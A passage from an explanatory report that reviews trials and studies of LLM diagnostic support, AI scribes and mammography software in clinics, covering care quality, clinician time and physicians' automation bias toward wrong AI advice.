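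As in the earlier study, the notes were better with AI Consult. The panel reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as great (1.28 to 2.36). Ratings of the treatment plan improved by about the same amount. But the researchers found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition, or in whether they prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents.

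### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult raised a red alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases.

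Clinicians refused the advice only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed it at least in part. Since most of the advice was sound, the most likely explanation is that clinicians often did some of what the alert suggested but left out something the panel thought important.

More than nine in ten red alerts were already sound, but clinicians acted fully on only about one in five. As in the trials with test cases, a better model would not by itself close that gap. A newer model might notice problems that GPT-4o missed, but reviewers cannot find those problems by checking only red alerts.

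Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of following harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, a 2026 critique of how researchers test medical LLMs, describes a safety study across 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Most of these recommendations involved unsuitable medication or left out a critical diagnosis. Clinicians in the study adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no patient who had been harmed.

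### When a physician examines the same patient

The Penda studies relied on written notes to judge the quality of care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also used the judgement of physicians who had examined the same patients. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and normally work under a nurse or physician.

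A health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. Neither version affected the patient's treatment. A physician at the clinic then took the history again, examined the patient and provided the care. Usually that evening or the next day, the same physician rated both plans without being told which one came after the LLM's comments. The study included 660 patients, but a software fault caused the plans for the first patients to appear in a fixed order. The ratings therefore use only the 491 patients seen after the repair, minus some with missing data.

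After receiving the feedback, health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. Yet the physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by 0.9 percentage points, which is well within chance. About 43% of plans lacked a diagnosis that the physician thought needed treatment, and that share did not change, with a margin of error of about two points. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%. Tests that the physician considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

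As a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with matching symptoms. The LLM's feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. Testing found anaemia in 49 patients. The health workers had planned an anaemia test for four of them before the feedback and for five after it. The physicians had ordered the test for only four of the 49, so their plans are an imperfect standard.

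Three academic physicians from Kano then reviewed the notes for 59 patients. These patients are not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the on-site physician thought the original plan especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The table shows how the ratings changed after LLM feedback, in percentage points.

| Rating of the health worker's plan | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
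|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the academic reviewers' figures, but it could explain all of the on-site physicians' figures. With so few patients, the first three rows do not prove that the two groups disagreed. The last row is clearer evidence of disagreement, because the academic reviewers strongly preferred the revised plan and the physicians who had met the patient did not.

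Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's feedback changed the plans for these patients, and the academic reviewers valued the extra care more highly than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study did not follow the patients for long enough to show who was right.

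The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the LLM's suggestions to follow. The LLM made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 classified the suggestions, and a suggestion can be good even if the physician did not think of it. Surveys of clinicians are weak evidence that patients benefit. The health workers nevertheless reported that the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of encounters, and at Penda every clinician with the tool who answered the survey thought it had improved their care.

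The LLM's advice was limited partly by the information it received. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and signs instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

### How better notes can differ from better care

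A chart reviewer can judge whether the plan fits the findings, but not whether the findings are right. If a 58-year-old man is tired and has lost weight, but the clinician never asks about his weight, she may write a tidy note about tiredness and order a thyroid test, and a reviewer could give the note full marks. AI Consult reads the same note, so it can't detect the missed weight loss either.

The tool also improves what the reviewer scores, because it asks for missing details and a fuller plan. Some of this improvement is real, since a prompt to record vital signs may lead the clinician to measure them, but some may only be better writing. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 instead of physicians rate the notes, the apparent reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. They suggest this may be because an LLM had helped shape the notes that another LLM was rating.

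A better care plan may not change how the patient feels two weeks later. The patient has to get the test or take the medicine, and the illness has to be one that treatment helps. Many of the infections that bring people to a clinic clear up anyway. Leaving out an unnecessary antibiotic is better care, but the patient recovers either way and may be less satisfied. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A tool that stopped poor prescribing could therefore send more patients to other providers, and a researcher who counted those visits as failures would conclude that care had become worse.

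Measuring patient outcomes at 14 days can also miss real benefits. If an alert about the man's old blood result led to an early colonoscopy, he would benefit months or years later. He would probably not count as a treatment failure at 14 days even if the clinician missed his cancer, because nobody would know yet. Better blood pressure control also takes years to prevent strokes. The Kenyan trial's result is therefore most informative about acute illness.

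*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures that clearly reflect the use of the LLM and measures that matter more to patients, such as mortality, which many other things also affect. The Nigerian laboratory tests fall somewhere in between. They show within days whether the clinician looked for a disease the patient had, but they exist for only a few conditions.

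The evidence from Kenya and Nigeria indicates that this kind of support improves written plans. It may also prevent some treatment failures, but neither country's data show that it does, and the Nigerian ratings suggest that relying on chart review alone can overstate the benefit.

### An AI interview before the visit in Boston

Google's AMIE takes the patient's history before the clinician meets the patient. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried it with 100 adults who had booked urgent-care appointments at an academic primary-care practice in Boston. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs many of its authors.

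Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the appointment, while a physician watched the conversation live and could stop it. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 and had no access to the patient's medical record. At the end of the conversation, it presented possible diagnoses to the patient. The clinician, a physician or nurse practitioner, received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The watching physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they added a clarification or correction in three cases.

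Two patients did not attend their appointments. For the other 98, three physicians read the records eight weeks later and agreed on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list. The list, which could contain up to seven conditions, included that diagnosis or something very close to it for 88 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three for 75% of patients and first for 56%.

These are good results for a system that could not examine patients or read their old blood tests. But the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Most of the clinicians who returned a survey had read AMIE's output before the visit. If AMIE's list influenced a clinician's diagnosis, that diagnosis counted as evidence that AMIE was right. Accuracy was somewhat higher for the unconfirmed diagnoses than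 for the confirmed ones, as we would expect if this happened, but the difference could be due to chance, and self-limiting complaints may also be easier to diagnose.

Evaluators who did not know the source rated the clinicians' and AMIE's lists of diagnoses about equally good but found the clinicians' management plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they had examined the patient and could read both the record and AMIE's transcript.

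Every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so there was no comparison group. The study therefore cannot show whether clinicians diagnosed better, or patients recovered sooner, than they would have without AMIE. In 57% of the surveys from clinicians who had read AMIE's output, the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit, but the study cannot show whether those changes were improvements.

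The study's 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare harm. If one conversation in 50 were dangerous, a study of this size would still have about a 13% chance of seeing none. The practice had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Brodeur and colleagues designed the study to test whether patients and clinicians could use AMIE with a physician watching, and it shows that they could.

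### Would physicians in richer countries benefit as much?

Physicians probably make fewer of the mistakes that AI Consult catches. The academic reviewers in Nigeria reported a serious error in the on-site physicians' notes for only two of the 59 selected patients. If physicians do make fewer of these mistakes, a tool that prevents the same share of them would help fewer patients, and a trial would have to be larger to detect the benefit.

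More training might also help clinicians tell good advice from bad. In the French kidney trial, physicians almost never gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, but they often failed to adopt a correct suggestion. So wrong advice may harm physicians' decisions less than it harmed those of the Nigerian health workers, but physicians may not gain much more from correct advice.

The patients differ as well. Only 136 of the 9,347 people in the Kenyan trial, or 1.5%, were over 55, and 60% had a fever or an infection. GPs in Madrid or Boston often see patients like a tired 58-year-old man who is losing weight, and the trial provides very little information about such people. An LLM might be more useful for them, because many diseases could explain their symptoms, but it might also prompt more scans and colonoscopies that find nothing.

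How a clinic is managed could matter as much as the clinician's profession. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues think that these high standards may have left less for AI to improve. But the same management system got clinicians to respond to the alerts. A small GP practice without such a system might have more errors to prevent, but the alerts might prevent a smaller share of them.

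There is less direct evidence from physicians in richer countries. Cusacovich and colleagues describe the evidence that LLMs improve physicians' performance as mixed, and the trials they cite used test cases. According to Brodeur and colleagues, research on conversational AI with real patients before the Boston study was either retrospective or limited to advice lines, telehealth and interviews before a specialist appointment. A newer randomised trial from Stanford and Google, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), compared AMIE-assisted care with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions. By the time such patients reach a cardiologist, someone has already decided that the heart is the likely problem, whereas a GP seeing a patient with tiredness still has to work out which part of the body to investigate.

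## Does AI support save the clinician time?

A diagnostic tool that didn't improve diagnosis could still be worth buying if it saved clinicians time. In the trials that timed clinicians, AI diagnostic support slowed them down or made little difference. There is better evidence of time savings for AI scribes and for software that reads mammograms, both of which take over work that people were already doing.

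### Two more minutes per case

After the 2024 GPT-4 trial, the same team ran a second trial on management, which means deciding which tests to order, whether to treat and how long to wait. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule that a scan happens to reveal in the upper part of a lung and that has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy might suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans might suit one who does not have long to live. Such cases often have several defensible answers.

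Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 US physicians each had an hour to work through up to five cases. About three-quarters were fully trained, most worked in internal medicine, and only six were family physicians. As in the 2024 trial, everyone had their usual resources and half could also use GPT-4. Physicians saw each case in stages and had to answer before seeing the next piece of information. A panel of five wrote the marking scheme for each case, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

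Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 on its own scored 43.7%. Scores were low because the scoring scheme gave points for every reasonable suggestion and hardly anyone would list them all, so they do not indicate poor care.

The physicians with GPT-4 also took longer, averaging 801.5 seconds per case compared with 690.2 seconds for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 119 seconds (17 to 221). The 46 physicians with GPT-4 completed 178 cases in their hour, and the 46 without it completed 197.

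Thinking for longer might explain a small part of the higher score. Each extra minute on a case was associated with only 0.6 more points, and adjusting for time reduced the advantage from 6.5 points to 5.4. Answer length mattered more. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). A chatbot makes it easy to write a long answer, and the scoring scheme took no points off for wrong suggestions. One reviewer did rate every response for possible harm and found little difference. He rated the likelihood of harm as high in 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without, and as medium in 8.5% and 11.4%.

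The researchers suggest that consulting the model may have worked as a "time out" in which physicians considered the patient's circumstances. They propose a trial with a third group that pauses and reconsiders without an LLM, to show how much of the benefit comes from the pause.

The two-minute difference may not hold in a clinic. The researchers told participants to put quality ahead of finishing every case, which a GP with a full waiting room cannot do. Even the physicians without GPT-4 spent more than 11 minutes on a case, longer than many GP appointments, and they had no patient to talk to or examine.

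### Shorter and longer visits in the other trials

The same researchers say the slowdown contrasts with the findings of earlier studies of LLMs in diagnosis, including their own 2024 trial. The difference may be due to the task, since a physician can stop once a diagnosis looks right, but there is always more to consider in a management question. The table compares the two trials with one simulation and two studies of real visits.

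| Study | Setting | Model | What clinicians without AI had | Time per case or visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Written cases, diagnosis | GPT-4 | Their usual resources | No slowdown with AI |
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025 | Written cases, management | GPT-4 | Their usual resources | Mean 690 seconds without AI, 802 with it |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Spoken consultations with a simulated patient | Assistant built on GPT-4o | Nothing | Mean 329 seconds without AI, 364 with it |
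| Korom and colleagues | Real visits in Kenya | GPT-4o | The same record system without visible alerts | Median 13.0 minutes without AI, 16.4 with it |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real visits in Kenya | GPT-4o | The same record system without alerts | Median 11 minutes in both groups |

In the Spanish simulation, the assistant added 35 seconds, or 10.7%, to the average consultation. The extra time does not seem to explain the gain in accuracy. Cusacovich and colleagues found that longer consultations were not clearly more accurate, and the gain persisted after they adjusted for duration. In practice, the assistant may add less than 35 seconds, because a GP working without it would sometimes spend time on a search.

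In the Kenyan trial, the median visit length was the same to the nearest minute with and without AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues describe the visits with it as slightly longer. A comparison of all the visits found a small shift towards longer ones, somewhere between zero and one minute. With more than 9,000 visits, even a shift that small can be distinguished from chance. Patients did not seem to mind. Of the 826 who answered a survey, 95% thought the length of their consultation was "just right", with no clear difference between the groups.

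The earlier study at the same clinics suggests a much larger increase in time per patient. The news site iAfrica reports a median of 16.43 minutes with AI Consult and 13.01 without it, an increase of about a quarter. One possible reason is that Penda ran a campaign to get clinicians to act on alerts, which it did not repeat for the trial. Acting on an alert, for example by going back to ask about chest pain, takes minutes rather than the second needed to dismiss it.

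Another possible reason is that clinicians changed when they typed. Korom and colleagues found that some used to write up visits afterwards, so an alert about a medicine might appear after the patient had collected it. Penda coached them to type during the visit and wait for the feedback. Depending on how the researchers timed visits, this could make a visit look longer even if the clinician's total work stayed the same. The two studies may also have timed visits differently, since even the clinicians without AI took about two minutes longer in the earlier one.

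Clinicians with AI Consult made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, as judged from their notes. If we take the larger figure of about three and a half extra minutes per visit at face value, they spent roughly an extra hour for each diagnostic error avoided, and also avoided at least one treatment error in that time. Many clinics would accept spending the hour if the errors were real and serious, but would find it harder to accept if many of them were gaps in the notes.

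### Where the minutes go

AI support adds work for the clinician, who has to read the output, check anything doubtful against the patient or a reference, and act on anything the software found that she had not. It can also spare her other work, such as searching a guideline, calling a colleague or puzzling over a case.

Some of the added work is easy to overlook. Penda's clinicians wrote about 110 more characters per visit with AI Consult, which takes around half a minute at an ordinary typing speed. They also had to wait for the software when Penda first switched it on in all its clinics, because so many requests went to the model at once that the answers came back slowly. Staff noticed the delay only when they sat with clinicians at work, and Penda then rewrote the code.

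An example with invented numbers shows how the parts add up for a GP with 20 visits a day. The 45 seconds for reading include a quick check.

| Part of the work | Visits affected | Time per visit | Effect on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the output | 20 | 45 seconds | 15 minutes longer |
| Acting on extra findings | 2 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes longer |
| Work avoided | 7 | 3 minutes | 21 minutes shorter |
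| Whole day | | | 2 minutes longer |

The tool shortens more than a third of the GP's visits, but she still finishes her day two minutes later than she would without it. It saves her 21 minutes and the extra findings take 8, which leaves 13 minutes for reading its output. To break even, she would have to keep that reading to 39 seconds per visit. If the software raised three extra findings a day instead of two, she would have only 27 seconds.

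Whether AI support saves the GP time depends most on how long she spends reading its output, because she reads it at every visit, even when it tells her nothing new. A maker can shorten this time by showing less, as Penda did with its green tick. The GP can also shorten it by skimming, but then she is more likely to miss a wrong suggestion.

The eight minutes for extra findings are different, because they may be the reason for having the tool. Few people would call a minute wasted if it went on the forgotten anaemia of the 58-year-old man who is losing weight. A minute spent on a false alarm may lead to more time spent in the endoscopy unit. Studies of consultation length don't count that time, or the several later visits that an early diagnosis can save.

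A daily total also doesn't show when the clinician gains or loses time. In ten-minute appointments, a four-minute overrun delays every later patient, but three minutes saved in an earlier visit may go unused because the next patient has not arrived.

Clinicians may spend less time reading alerts as they gain practice, because they trigger fewer of them. At the start of the Penda study, the first check of the clinician's entries gave a red alert in about 45% of visits. By the end, the rate had fallen to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts but stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out.

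### When the physician only signs off

The effect on clinician time changes if the software conducts the interview and the physician reads the file later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using g-AMIE, a system Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One component questions the patient, starting broadly and then asking questions that help distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. Another checks each message before it is sent and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or advice for that patient. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities. After the interview, a third component drafts the note and a message to the patient. The physician sees both next to the full transcript, then either sends the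 message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician in the early years of practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers were also forbidden to give advice, which is unnatural for a physician. Twenty primary-care physicians with more experience then reviewed the files without knowing who had done each interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

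g-AMIE did better than both human groups. Its notes put the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, according to an AI grader, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It also asked about more of the warning symptoms on the examiners' checklist, though it still missed about a third of them. The independent physicians gave the combined work of interviewer and reviewer a favourable rating in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, against 35.0% and 43.3% for the human groups. They judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, which was still more often than for either human group.

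The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%, but they consistently corrected invented details. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers had no training in this way of working, and that reviewers and raters may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or explaining things to the patient.

Signing off a g-AMIE file took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but this comparison is weak. The experiment included no ordinary consultations, so the consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE with different participants and scenarios. Physicians in that study had to type their questions, which is slower than talking, so the time saved over a spoken visit could be much smaller. However, the g-AMIE researchers chose conditions that were harder on average than those in the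 earlier study, which may have lengthened the reviews and understated the saving.

The figure also leaves out later consultations. The reviewers rejected g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of scenarios and asked for a consultation instead. If each of those patients then had a full-length consultation, the saving would fall from 40% to about 33%. It would fall further with real patients, because some need a physical examination. A man who is losing weight, for example, needs his abdomen examined, which can't be done in a text chat with an actor. The saving depends mostly on how many real patients would need an appointment anyway, and that number is unknown.

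A shorter task is not always easier. In Google's own account of the work, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), physicians described the reviewing as mentally demanding. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than those of the human interviewers and took slightly longer to review. A physician who reviews such notes all morning may tire sooner than one who talks to patients, but the experiment did not test a full day of reviewing.

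### AI scribes save minutes, mostly in note-writing

AI scribes have a simpler task. The clinician has to produce a note anyway, so a usable draft replaces work and adds only the time to check it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who received an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025 and those who did not.

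For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall (9.1 to 17.7). A Mass General Brigham press release, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, calls these reductions "daily", which is correct only for a clinician who has eight hours of appointments that day. NEJM Clinician converts the overall figure to about two minutes per hour of care. Reading the 13.4 minutes as a saving per visit would overstate the saving more than tenfold for a clinician with a full day of patients.

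The saving is also small compared with the total. Before they had a scribe, these clinicians spent about 7.4 hours working in patient records for every eight hours of appointments, counting evenings and days off, and the scribe reduced that by 3%.

Primary-care clinicians saved more time, spending 26.9 fewer minutes on documentation and 25.0 fewer minutes in the record. For someone who sees 16 patients in eight hours, that is about a minute and a half per visit. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits also saved more time than average, but only about a third of those who received one used it that often.

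This study was not randomised, and at four of the five institutions clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who volunteer for one may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect how their working time changes. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and Rotenstein and colleagues summarise two. One trial tested two scribe products, and documentation time fell by 9.5% with one product but did not fall with the other. In the other trial, total time in the record fell, but after-hours work did not fall once the researchers excluded outliers. So at least some products appear to save clinicians time.

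Studies of AI scribes need a comparison group because time spent in the health record can fall for other reasons. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Over the same period, their colleagues without a scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The reduction was therefore only 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, larger among scribe users, whereas a before-and-after study of those users alone would have shown a reduction of half a minute. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, time in the health record fell by 2.0 minutes per appointment among clinicians with a scribe and by 0.4 minutes among those without.

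An AI scribe can reduce typing without shortening the visit. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a simulation of primary-care visits in which documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Encounters with a scribe were not significantly shorter, however, and clinicians spent additional time reviewing and correcting the draft.

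### Mammography can drop a whole reading

Software can save more time when it removes an entire task. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial there, software assessed the images first and determined which mammograms needed only one reading. The remaining radiologist might spend a little longer on what the software had marked, but a second radiologist no longer had to read those images. Vedadi and colleagues cite mammography as a field where AI has cut workload significantly with no loss in cancer detection.

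Usually only one GP sees the patient, so general practice has no second reading to drop, and AI diagnostic support gives the GP something more to read. To save as much time as in Swedish screening, the software would have to take over a whole step, as g-AMIE does with the interview. It would also be harder to show that the GP could safely skip that step. A screening programme can test whether the second reading is needed by counting the cancers it finds with and without it, but GPs look for hundreds of diseases rather than one, and many of their patients never get a firm diagnosis to count.

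### What clinicians report and what the logs record

Clinicians' estimates of the time they save can be much higher than the measured figures. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, the record system logged 13.6 fewer minutes of note-writing per day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most of the clinicians reported saving hours each week on record work outside clinic time.

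The two results measure slightly different things, since one is about notes and the other about evenings and weekends. They also cover different groups: every participant could answer the survey, while the log analysis included only the heavy users, who were 57% of participants. Limiting the logs to heavy users should have made the logged saving larger, so it cannot explain why the survey result was higher.

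A vendor's evaluation can have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe in a European health system, and its authors include staff of Tandem Health, which sells the scribe. The study used the notes to measure how much clinicians edited the drafts, but its evidence on time comes from 177 clinicians who estimated their own savings. All of them had fully adopted the scribe, so the estimates leave out anyone who tried it and gave up.

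Physicians' satisfaction is an even poorer guide to whether AI saves time. The physicians in Madrid rated their AI assistant 4.46 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, although their consultations were 10.7% (35 seconds) longer with it. They may have thought the extra time was worthwhile, or they may not have noticed it.

Clinicians could also be right that a tool makes the day easier even if it saves few minutes. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-system study, said in the press release that the time saved on documentation is unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout that other studies have linked to scribes. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory while the next patient waits. The evidence on burnout is mixed, though, and the one-group pilot found no significant change.

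### Who gets the time that is saved?

A clinician who saves 20 minutes can spend them with patients, go home earlier or see more people. Rotenstein and colleagues did not track how clinicians used the time, but documentation time fell by more than total time in the record, so clinicians evidently spent part of the saving on other tasks there. The researchers mention checking notes for accuracy, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results.

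There is little sign that physicians got more rest. Across all clinicians, work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight hours of appointments, but the interval runs from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of 0.5, so there may have been no change. Among fully trained physicians, the estimated change was almost exactly zero.

The time saved also didn't lead to many more appointments. Clinicians with a scribe saw about one extra patient every two weeks, an increase of 1.7%. In primary care, where the time savings were larger than average, the estimate was 0.18 extra visits per week, and the true figure could be zero. That leaves most of the 25 minutes saved in primary care unexplained. Some of it may have gone to longer conversations with patients or to catching up after a late start, but nobody measured either.

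Nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked 19.7 fewer minutes outside scheduled hours and saw about two more patients a week. Physicians gained on neither measure, and the study does not explain the difference.

These results come from institutions that did not require clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. The additional visits and billing brought in about $167 a month per clinician. A clinic that pays more than this for each licence has a financial reason to ask for more visits, which could leave clinicians working the same hours but seeing more patients.

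Diagnostic support takes extra time, and if nobody changes the schedule, those minutes come from the next patient's appointment or the clinician's lunch. A clinic could offset them with the time a scribe saves. If AI support added 35 seconds per visit, as it did in the Spanish simulation, a GP with 16 visits a day would need about nine extra minutes. The average primary-care saving from a scribe would cover that and leave a quarter of an hour. At the three and a half minutes per visit that iAfrica reports for Penda, the GP would need almost an hour, and the scribe would save less than half of that.

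## Why do physicians accept wrong AI advice, and how often?

In the French kidney trial, physicians lost only one correct answer because of wrong AI suggestions. In one imaging experiment, radiologists' answers matched the AI's wrong diagnosis up to 80% of the time. Such studies differ in their physicians, tasks and software, and in what the researchers counted.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

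Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A physician with this bias relies on the software's answer instead of examining the evidence herself.

This definition of automation bias depends on how a physician decides, not on whether she is right. A GP who accepts a correct suggestion without checking anything has shown automation bias, even though no error resulted. If she checks a wrong suggestion against the patient's history and blood results and still finds it convincing, she has made an ordinary mistake.

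Physicians are sensible to rely on a tool that is usually right, just as they rely on laboratory measurements without repeating them by hand. A physician's trust in the tool is reasonable if it matches how often the tool is right in similar cases, and if she still notices evidence against its advice.

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice. The "weight of advice" is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). If a GP first puts a patient's cancer risk at 2%, the software says 6% and she settles on 4%, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while GPs in an earlier study of AI cancer-risk assessments gave it about 0.54. Moving halfway is about right when the advice is independent of the first estimate and equally good,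 so the GPs' higher weight isn't in itself a sign of bias.

### When the software stays silent

A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues measured both in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient.

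Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1% of scenarios. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8.3%. In a third set of scenarios, the software ignored the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one. The students then missed the unsafe drug in 77.8% of scenarios and left out the safe one in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. They knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and the alerts linked to a drug reference that would have shown whether they were right.

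The false alarm may have drawn attention away from the real error, so the 77.8% doesn't measure the effect of silence alone. The participants were also students, and the alerts were short warnings rather than an LLM's reasoning. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a radiology study with similar results, in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught without it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the effect is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

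This matters for tools such as AI Consult, whose green tick a clinician might take as an all-clear. The LLM experiments below test how physicians respond to wrong advice, but reveal little about how physicians respond when an LLM raises no concern.

### The trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team at LUMS led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi tested whether AI training protects physicians from wrong AI advice. The team recruited 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

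Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, as well as conventional resources, for every case. The 22 physicians in the control group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be "subtle yet clinically significant" and recognisable to a trained doctor, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

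Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The mean score was 84.9% in the control group and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

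Both groups saw sound advice in the other three cases. If the planted errors did not lower scores there, the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, where it was roughly 23 to 28 points. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5, against 19.7), as we would expect if bad advice greatly worsened some answers and did not affect others.

The marking scheme may have enlarged the difference. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), as registered on the AEA RCT Registry, planned to give two points for the best answer for the most likely diagnosis. The registration that MedPath reproduces gave 18 points for that answer and one for a plausible diagnosis elsewhere on the list. A planted error that changed the physician's first choice would therefore lower the score far more under the second scheme. The result for the most likely diagnosis does not depend on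 this weighting, and it shows a difference in the same direction.

### What an error rate of one half can show

The researchers assigned physicians to the groups at random, so the planted errors probably caused the lower scores. The training evidently did not remove the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. GPT-4o's age matters less here than in most trials because the researchers chose where the advice would be wrong.

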